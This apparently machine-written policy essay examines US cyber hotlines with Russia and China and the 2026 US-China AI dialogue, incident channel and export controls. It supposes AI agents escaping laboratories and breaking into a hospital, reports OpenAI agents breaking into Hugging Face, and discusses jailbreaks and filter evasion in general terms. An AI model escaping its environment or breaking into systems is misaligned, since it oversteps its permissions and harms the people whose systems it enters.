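Cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more closely than missile tests or mid-air collisions do. They mostly happen on private networks, and the victim often can't tell who is behind them. The best proof may come from spying, which the victim's government won't want to discuss. The United States has nevertheless agreed with both Russia and China on ways to talk about cyberattacks.

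### Three links to Moscow

The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links that Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on in June 2013. The two countries' computer emergency response teams, the government specialists who help defend networks, would regularly exchange technical details of malicious software that appeared to come from the other's territory. For more serious incidents, officials could send formal questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled missile notices around the clock. In a crisis, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council could talk over a secure voice line.

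The link between the technicians is the best designed of these, because it lets them report a problem without accusing anybody. If an infected computer in Samara is attacking a bank in Dallas, the American team can send the computer's address and ask the Russian team to clean it up. The computer's owner may not know about the attack. But the White House document gives no rule for when to pass such a report to more senior people, so someone would have to decide that during an incident.

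A joint working group on cyber threats held its first meeting that November. A few months later Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States suspended the presidential commission that the group was part of. The link through the nuclear centres stayed open, and the United States used it in the last days of the 2016 presidential election.

### The warning of October 2016

Obama warned Russia in September 2016 against interfering in the election. On 31 October, eight days before the vote, his administration sent a further message through the nuclear centres. The White House later confirmed that the message concerned "malicious cyberactivity" aimed at state election systems, according to a New York Times report quoted by Election Law Blog. According to NBC Philadelphia, the administration wrote that states must obey international law online too, even the rules of war, and warned that it would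 hold Russia to this. The press said Obama had used the "Red Phone", although the system sends emails with attachments.

The 2013 terms describe this link as a way to make inquiries. By October 2016 the United States had already publicly blamed Russia for interfering in its election, so it used the link to deliver a threat. The Kremlin publicly denied interfering. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the system as an ordinary line for phone calls between heads of state, a statement that Voice of America rated false.

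Russia did not step up its activity as the vote approached, but American officials weren't ready to say that deterrence had worked, according to Wiener Zeitung's *In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente*. We don't know what Russia would have done without the message. WikiLeaks kept publishing emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman until the election, so the message didn't end the interference.

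The message also leaked. Within two months, a senior intelligence official had given NBC details of it and called it muddled. emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of “Red Phone” Call* (2016), a blog post, criticised the leak and pointed out that Russia cut back its communications with Washington a day later. Relations were so bad by then that Russia hardly needed the leak as a reason. But a Chinese official drafting an admission about a runaway AI agent would surely write less if he expected it to reach the American media within months.

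### What Obama and Xi agreed

China and the United States had their own working group on cyber issues until May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China then suspended the group, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016).

By the summer of 2015 Obama had given the Treasury power to freeze the assets of people involved in serious cyberattacks, and newspapers reported that he was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) mentions reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's urging shortly before Xi's state visit that September.

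During the visit, the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a commercial advantage. Their agreement did not rule out hacking for ordinary espionage. American officials had long distinguished between the two kinds of hacking, and Rollins and colleagues thought China appeared to accept the distinction for the first time. They also noted doubts about whether the agreement reflected the Chinese military's intentions.

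Both governments published the terms in almost identical English, in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Each side promised to give timely answers when the other asked for information or help with a cyberattack, and to help investigate attacks coming from its territory as far as its own laws allowed. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well the two sides had answered such requests. Officials could use a new hotline to escalate requests that ran into trouble, so it was more for handling complaints than for warning of attacks.

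The hotline with China took more than fourteen months to set up. At their first meeting, in December 2015, the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). China sent officials from its police, intelligence, justice and industry ministries, among others. It apparently sent no one from the defence ministry, although the hackers charged in 2014 were soldiers. The two sides held a tabletop exercise in April 2016, settled the hotline's scope and procedures in June, and announced its launch that December. If the 2026 incident channel takes as long, it will open in the winter of 2027, and the AI agents it handles may be different from today's.

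### Whether the hacking fell

The best public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives some of the monthly figures, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. They appear to include every break-in still active that month, so one that lasted six months would be counted six times.

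Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that China seemed to be keeping its promise. But FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made the promise. Segal (2016) therefore warned in *Cyber Week in Review* against taking FireEye's report as proof that the agreement was working.

FireEye gave much of the credit to changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter central control. His anti-corruption campaign also made it riskier for officers to use government computers and staff to steal for private clients.

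Others credit American prosecutors with the decline. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* cites John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's work against economic espionage and pointed to the indictments of May 2014. The decline began within weeks of the indictments, but the timing also fits Xi's reforms, because he took charge of a new committee on internet security in February 2014. The dates alone can't separate the two explanations.

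The hackers may instead have become harder to catch. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, mostly on its customers' networks. It found no coordinated change in methods across the groups, though one group replaced its tools after a public report exposed them. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations later described the view that Beijing had always meant to keep hacking and only wanted to stop getting caught.

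Hackers hiding their attacks better probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The NSA has sources that FireEye lacks, and Reuters' *China violating anti-hacking agreement* quotes the NSA's Rob Joyce as saying in November 2018 that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement. He also said that China was by then violating it. The agreement can't have started the decline, which was already under way, but the threat of sanctions that led to the agreement may have kept attacks down for a while.

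Joyce had seen hacking pick up again over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged hacking broke the 2015 promise. The ministry had taken part in the cybercrime talks from the start. If the charges are true, one of the Chinese bodies responsible for answering American complaints was behind some of the attacks.

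By then the talks had largely lapsed. Donald Trump's administration had replaced them with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met in October 2017. The two sides confirmed the 2015 terms, kept the hotline and hoped to meet again in 2018. According to The Diplomat (2018), a year later the new dialogue and the three others that Trump and Xi set up alongside it had each met only once.

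### Why accusations are so hard to prove

American officials who want to complain to Beijing about a break-in must first work out who did it, which is called attribution. Analysts examine the intruders' software, the servers they used, the language settings on their tools and the hours they worked. FireEye writes that it never finds a single conclusive clue and has to build a case from many small ones, some of which the hackers may have planted. Even strong evidence that the hackers were in China doesn't show that the government sent them, because criminals, contractors and patriotic amateurs work there too.

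Proof of the Chinese government's involvement is more likely to come from an intercepted conversation or from secret access to the hackers' own computers. If Washington showed this proof to Beijing, the hackers would learn how American agencies were watching them and put a stop to it. In *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, an analysis of the 2015 terms, the law firm Akin Gump expected the American government to withhold proof in some cases for this reason.

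But an accusation without proof is easy to deny. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly blamed a Chinese army unit for years of theft from companies. Hong Lei, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called unfounded accusations based on preliminary results "irresponsible and unprofessional". An American complaint with the classified details removed would have invited the same answer.

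Mandiant could publish its evidence because its work does not depend on secret government sources. The chairs of the House and Senate intelligence committees then endorsed its findings without releasing any secrets. This arrangement has become convenient for the American government, though a Chinese official can reasonably point out that Mandiant sells protection against Chinese hackers.

Prosecutors use indictments in a similar way. They can name the hackers and describe what they did in as much detail as the intelligence agencies will allow. The accused rarely come to an American court, so judges and juries rarely test the evidence. Indictments also make it harder to keep talking. China suspended the working group in 2014 in response to one.

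Governments can cooperate day to day by exchanging "indicators", such as the internet address of a server that sends malicious software, or a sample of the software itself. An indicator helps the other side find and clean infected machines, and usually reveals little about how the sender obtained it. In December 2016 the United States and China planned to exchange indicators regularly and tell each other how useful the indicators had been, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

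Indicators work well because they don't establish who is to blame. FireEye watched one suspected Chinese group use hacked servers in the United States to attack organisations elsewhere. American technicians could use such a server's address to find the machine and disconnect it, but the address would make the attacker appear to be American.

### When the sender reports its own model

Much of this difficulty doesn't arise in the Chengdu case. The American company ran the agents and has the logs, so nobody needs to spy to trace the agents' origin. The logs may contain trade secrets, but sharing them doesn't expose an intelligence source. Chinese officials also have more reason to believe an American who admits fault than one who accuses China. For accidents, an AI channel therefore has an advantage over the cyber links, which governments have mostly used to complain about each other.

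That advantage depends on the company noticing the escape and its government deciding to report it. If the hospital finds the agents first, Chinese investigators have to work out who is responsible, as with any cyberattack. AI makes this harder when the model is open-weight, because even if they recognise the model from the way the agents work, they learn little about who is using it. Agents built on a Chinese model could break into the hospital from servers in Singapore on the instructions of someone in Texas.

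The need to protect intelligence sources can also delay contact. Suppose the NSA learns from its monitoring that an agent has escaped from the laboratory in Hangzhou, and Beijing hasn't reported it. American officials could warn the hospital in Ohio, but asking Beijing about the agent would hint at how they knew of it. They might prefer to wait until the hospital's technicians found evidence they could cite instead.

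Deliberate attacks are harder still to handle. A government that sent the agents on purpose could say nothing, or it could use the incident channel to falsely report an accident. The other side can partly test such a report by asking the sender to stop the agents at once and hand over a record of their task. If the sender claims to have shut them down but the hospital still sees them at work the next day, the report becomes less believable. The test is better at exposing sabotage than theft, because an immediate stop proves little when the sender may already have the patient records.

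The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an accident while continuing to spy on each other. In 2015 they tried to separate commercial theft from ordinary espionage, and even that distinction was hard to apply. FireEye often saw hackers take things such as navigation technology, which could serve a company or an air force. Neither government is likely to promise to report an agent it sent to spy on the other's ministries.

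Military talks offer little help in drawing such a line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, Americans asked Chinese participants whether articles by Chinese defence analysts on the risk of misreading cyber operations reflected official thinking. The Chinese participants advised them to read only official documents, such as the white paper on military strategy, which gives no guidance on the subject.

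### The five questions for the cyber links

Officials could lawfully exchange indicators and general warnings on the links with both Russia and China. The 2015 terms with China left each country's laws in place, so they created no new right to release evidence. Some exchanges may have become harder since then, because China's 2021 rules restrict what its companies can tell foreigners about unpublished software flaws.

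The United States already had a hotline to Russia in October 2016, but it sent its message only eight days before the election. Officials had spent weeks deciding what to say in public and in private, and a faster line would not have shortened those discussions. The lawyers in the Chengdu case could cause a similar delay.

It is unclear whether anyone answered the US-China hotline. Neither the joint summary from its launch nor the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) gives an example of its use. The 2015 arrangement did provide for ministers to regularly review how quickly each side had replied, which most hotlines lack. The new incident channel could use such a review, because a government that ignored an alert would at least have to explain why at the next meeting.

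Whether recipients believed a message depended mostly on whether they could check it. A Chinese technician can run a malware sample from the United States on an isolated computer and see what it does, even without trusting the sender. Moscow and Beijing denied the accusations against them, and American officials had often withheld evidence that might have made those denials more awkward.

The Russian link stayed open after the break over Crimea, probably because it used a centre that both countries already kept open for missile notices. The US-China hotline formally remained in place after the change of president in 2017, but the ministers who were supposed to review its use did not meet in the following year.

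## The official AI talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them six months earlier in California, at a meeting that also restored military contacts. The talks since then have mostly produced statements, which required neither government to reveal secrets. The harder problem has been finding people on each side who understand the models, have the power to act and are free to talk to the other government.

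### Who went to Geneva

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator had supporting roles.

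Beijing came to the meeting seeing AI as one part of its wider relationship with Washington, much as it had seen climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised session on safety and misuse. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, such as the chip controls. An official responsible for the whole relationship has good reason to raise chips, but the Americans were unlikely to bargain over them in a meeting about safety.

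In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says instead that generalists staffed the channel. The two accounts seem to use different standards for who counts as technical. Chhabra and Center knew technology policy well, so they were technical compared with officials from a regional department, but neither came from a body that tests models.

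Both governments called the meeting constructive and later agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place, and Biden left office eight months after Geneva. Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the change of president mainly because the people running it had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. That probably gives staffing too much weight. Geopolitechs notes that Trump's new administration was lukewarm about safety talks and dealt with Beijing mostly on chips. The cybercrime talks that began in 2015 also lapsed under a new president, even though they included police and intelligence ministries with plenty of authority.

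### The statement in Lima

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi reached one understanding on AI, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The two countries could say this easily because each wanted to keep humans in control anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it. Neither government had to describe its command system, explain how it uses AI to detect missiles, or accept an inspection.

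The statement is therefore hard to check, and it covers very little. Both governments could claim to have kept their word even if a computer had identified the attack, chosen the targets and recommended a launch, as long as a president made the final decision. Even so, before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called the statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

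### From the Beijing summit to the September talks

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials now had to worry about a model their own specialists could not examine.

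Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Trump told Fox News afterwards that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House published no matching announcement at the time.

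By early September the two sides were preparing for talks in the middle of the month, although a Treasury spokesperson said they "may meet in October". Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, citing unnamed sources, that Washington wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks by AI and to complain that Chinese companies were training models on the output of American ones. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue between the two countries, was sounding out Chinese officials on the American proposals.

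One of those proposals was to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The people who know most about the models would then handle the exchange. They would still be subject to export controls and Chinese data law, and an American company might wonder how its government would later view a technical conversation it had been encouraged to have.

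The AI talks took place in September as part of the two countries' eighth round of trade talks, which also covered tariff cuts and plans for joint councils on trade and investment. China's commerce ministry described them on 24 September as the two sides' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were probably held on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel when he met Chinese officials that weekend.

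Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article about the November agenda from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. That person said time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. This may explain why the summit produced so little detail about the channel.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

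The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and the passages match almost line by line.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of" the dialogue |
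| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American wording allowed an earlier session, while the Chinese wording fixed the month. Both texts call it the "next" exchange, which makes the September session the first. According to The Straits Times, the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", but the State Council kept using "AI". Diplomats can manage with two names for a dialogue, but duty officers would do better to agree on one before they have to translate an urgent message.

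Both governments promised to establish the channel, but neither said that it already existed. The State Council used similarly cautious wording for the dialogue, although the first session had already taken place.

Chinese expectations for the channel go beyond either text. An article by Yuyuan Tantian called for the November session to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and then to decide which incidents each side must report, how soon, what the report should contain and what happens if a government fails to send one. A penalty for failing to report would be new, and it would be difficult to apply to an accident inside a laboratory, which the other government might never discover. The article also called for other countries to have more of a say.

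The foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva, has since stepped back. On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On 8 October, another reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn reported that the ministry's Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it.

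### Shenzhen and after

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would include an exchange of testing practices and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Washington had not published its own account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

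Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He did not say what the regulations would require. It is hard to guess, because less than three months earlier both governments had signed a G20 agreement that discourages AI-specific regulation.

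Bessent gave more detail on human control of military AI, but his wording varied. He told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that a human should be involved before a "major military operation" begins. A drone that fired at a single truck without human involvement would break the first of these rules but might well satisfy the other two.

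According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting contains the military understanding. Xi's reported remark on human control was about AI in general. The Lima statement was much narrower, but the White House put it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations in wartime unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans. He said China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. The Pentagon is also expanding its use of AI, and in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

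It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks, with meetings in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin ran a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a note that the exchange was due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, and neither has publicly confirmed that the incident channel is working.

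Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda, and the meeting between the two leaders will probably get most of the attention. A Reuters report in AsiaOne suggests that they will have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to their trade truce.

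AI's place on the agenda is less certain. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, said he hoped 2027 would be a "year of implementation". In Lianhe Zaobao's account, he listed four priorities, including trade, law enforcement and coordination on global governance, but did not mention the AI Dialogue by name.

### Who can test a model and who can decide

Even if Bessent and He Lifeng announce a working channel in Miami, they would still need someone to judge the messages. Asia Society argues that in both governments, the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with authority, a problem it calls the expertise-authority gap.

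On the American side, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models, so its staff regularly see how the leading systems behave. But the companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI can't stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out Trump's order on AI and cyber security. The centre has also assessed Chinese models, sometimes in a politically charged way, which makes it an awkward partner for Beijing.

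The NSA has far more influence. It knows a great deal about hacking, and under the June order its director decides which models need special treatment. Asia Society doubts that a security agency can replace CAISI in other kinds of testing, such as judging how a model behaves in different deployments. It also thinks the NSA is unlikely to join the first sessions with China, because it is an intelligence agency. The NSA may therefore be the US body least able to talk frankly with Beijing about cyberattacks, despite its expertise and authority.

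Treasury can talk to Beijing, and Bessent can get a decision from Trump, but the department has little experience with AI and few staff for this work. If a Chinese official told Bessent's team that an AI agent had escaped but could not copy itself to other machines, the team would have to ask CAISI or the NSA whether to believe it.

Asia Society sees a promising exception in the Energy Department, whose specialists have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. It suggests that technical exchange might start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, because neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. The two countries do share that interest, but American law protects nuclear weapon design more strictly than almost anything else, so an Energy Department team could discuss its methods in Beijing only in very general terms. Biological risks look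 like an easier place to start.

CAISI's obvious Chinese counterpart is CnAISDA, the network of institutions that represents China in AI safety exchanges. It is not a government agency and does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the American list of restricted organisations since 2025. A CAISI scientist would need legal advice before comparing methods with the academy's staff.

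Authority in Beijing is spread across many bodies. Public generative AI services need approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which also requires security assessments. CAISI lacks this power, but the Cyberspace Administration is mainly concerned with online content and data. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the police deal with cybercrime, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. No single body both specialises in the dangers of frontier models and has authority over the others.

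He Lifeng is responsible for finance and trade. The internet regulator reports to a party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has an important role, and another vice premier oversees the industry ministry. A duty officer who receives an American alert would first have to work out which of these bodies to call.

Chinese officials can start from the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency team published in September 2025. It covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, and grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. American negotiators could use it to draft a definition of an incident without revealing the NSA's classified threshold.

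Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, uses the same phrase for a slightly different gap in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She says the expertise is mainly in companies, universities and safety organisations, while the authority is in government. Her version fits a runaway agent better, because the laboratory that built the agent would know about its escape before CAISI did. She suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. That would be quicker than waiting for either government to create a single AI authority, though each side would need an up-to-date list of whom to contact about what.

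### What the talks are for

MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and technical experts to share ways of testing models and reducing risks, without asking for anything in return. They would start with cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models. If trust improved, the talks could later cover red lines, which are limits that neither side should cross.

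Paul Triolo expected more from the dialogue. He thought it could create a crisis mechanism, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, stolen models and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Triolo was closer on the crisis mechanism, since the governments agreed two months later to set up the incident channel, but they have not published any red lines.

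The modest proposal may also require more disclosure than the ambitious one, because a useful lesson about testing reveals more than an alert does. MacCarthy and Schonander could fairly reply that the exchange can start with public information. That would suit CAISI's scientists and their Chinese counterparts, who have had little serious contact so far.

Chris McGuire wants the talks to aim for some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest constraints on American capabilities. He would keep export controls out of the discussion and tighten them separately. His goal would do the most to slow a dangerous race if both sides complied, but it would also be the hardest to reconcile with secrecy, because each government would want proof that the other had not secretly trained a stronger model. Beijing might reasonably object to accepting limits on its models while Washington restricted its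 access to chips.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, avoids this difficulty with "parallel" action. Each country would adopt safety measures for its own benefit and tell the other what it was doing, so neither would need to verify that the other was keeping a bargain. The Lima statement worked roughly like this. But parallel action helps little when a precaution is expensive and a company fears that its foreign rival will skip it.

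Xiao accepts that distrust will continue and looks for practical work that can proceed despite it. She suggests voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable, a technical working group that meets regularly, and safe places for researchers to disagree. She writes that some scientists need assurance that joining an exchange will not make later travel harder. She thinks subjects such as protecting children from AI may be the least sensitive, though agreement on those would do little to prepare either government for a runaway AI agent.

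She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. The United States issued its latest chip rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures. The leaders still had a friendly meeting, but their example may not help a Chinese scientist deciding whether it's safe to answer an American colleague's question about testing.

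I think the two governments should get the alert working first, because it conflicts least with both countries' secrecy rules and China's negotiators seem to want it. They can compare published testing methods at the same time. Red lines will probably have to wait until officials can define them without classified scores, and the kind of constraints McGuire wants would need more openness than either side has offered.

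### The five questions for the AI talks

Officials could lawfully say what they had to say, since neither the Lima statement nor the 2026 announcements contain technical detail. The exchange of testing practices will be the first real test of whether they still can, and Bessent will need to decide beforehand what his specialists may explain.

Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the next official session on AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while the two governments were still deciding when to meet. An incident channel could have been open by then if the governments had kept the Geneva talks going, although they had not yet agreed to build one.

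In Geneva, each side responded to the other largely by raising a different subject. Since May 2026, Chinese officials have pressed for the talks and treated them as a major result of the summits. This makes an early reply from Beijing more likely than the history of the military phone lines suggests, though nobody outside the two governments can yet say whether a duty officer would send that reply.

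Neither country can check the other's promises about human control. Either could make a false promise and face few consequences unless a leak or an accident exposed it.

The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US presidency changed hands in 2025. The new dialogue depends heavily on the current leaders, and Trump has about two years left in office. NDTV reported that he told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge.

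## Export controls on AI models and chips in 2026

A new US export control on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In June, the US government had also used export control law to cut foreigners off from an AI model. The companies that would have to share what they know for the safety talks are also subject to these controls, even if officials in Washington can treat the two as separate.

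### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Since April, Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, only with selected organisations, none of them Chinese. The scheme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

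Asia Society traces the order to the Export Administration Regulations and describes it more narrowly, as a ban on "foreign nationals" using Fable 5. The government feared that foreign adversaries or non-state groups would "jailbreak" the model, which means wording requests to get around its safeguards. In both accounts, officials worried about who could use the model rather than about files crossing a border.

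A ban on foreign nationals would cover a German engineer in California as well as a hacker in Shanghai. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so most of the people it had to cut off were probably in friendly countries. Companies that sell access online rarely know their customers' citizenship, which may be why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone.

The Commerce Department can act this quickly because the regulations let it tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia selling its best chips to China, weeks before it published a rule. The June order looks similar, since the government addressed it to one company.

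The legal argument for controlling use of a model is less familiar. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier Commerce advice that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends no "commodity, software, or technology to the user". Using an AI model over the internet looks much like renting computing power. The government could reply that a model's answers about hacking are themselves technology, but that would better justify banning certain answers than banning all use by foreigners.

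### What a company could still say about a controlled model

If Chinese officials had asked Anthropic about Fable 5 while the order was in force, they might have wanted the model's weights, access to it, or information about its behavior.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without its maker's help, so Anthropic would be unlikely to give them to Beijing even if the law allowed it. The published law on weights has become looser. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a control on the weights of advanced models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The chip rule of November 2026 then removed the control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Other controls, such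 as those on military uses, remain.

The June order restricted use of Fable 5, so a Chinese specialist could not have tried the model, even to check that its safeguards worked. A live demonstration would also have been risky, since SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists demonstrations, telephone discussions and training sessions among the ways to release controlled technology to a foreigner.

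Facts about a model's behaviour are much safer to share, because nobody can run or rebuild a model from them. One example is a warning that "Fable 5 left its test environment at noon and is contacting these addresses." From a test score, such as the share of simulated networks a model broke into, a rival could learn how strong the model is but not how to make one. Neither MacCarthy and Schonander nor Asia Society describes the order as forbidding such statements. Anthropic could probably have made them to a Chinese official, provided they contained no government secrets.

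A jailbreak is harder to discuss. If Anthropic had found one that worked on Fable 5, Chinese developers would have learned most from the exact wording, because jailbreaks that work on one model often work on others. But the wording would also have unlocked the answers that the US government was trying to keep from foreign adversaries. Anthropic could have withheld the wording and said only which kind of safeguard the jailbreak defeated. Chinese engineers could then have looked for the same weakness in their own models, though more slowly.

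Anthropic could also have explained in general terms how Fable 5 blocks questions about hacking, and discussed anything it had already published. It is less clear whether the company could have discussed an unpublished filter, because a person who knows exactly how the filter sorts questions can write ones that get through. Its lawyers would probably have asked the Commerce Department before allowing that discussion.

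Now that the published control on weights is gone, Washington may restrict a particular model mainly by sending an order to a single company. Engineers preparing for a meeting in Beijing can't look up a future order as they could a published rule. MacCarthy and Schonander call the affair a "debacle" and a setback to stable AI governance in the United States. It is an especially bad precedent for a channel that needs companies to speak quickly. Commerce could remove much of the doubt by stating in any future order that the company may still warn victims and foreign governments about an accident.

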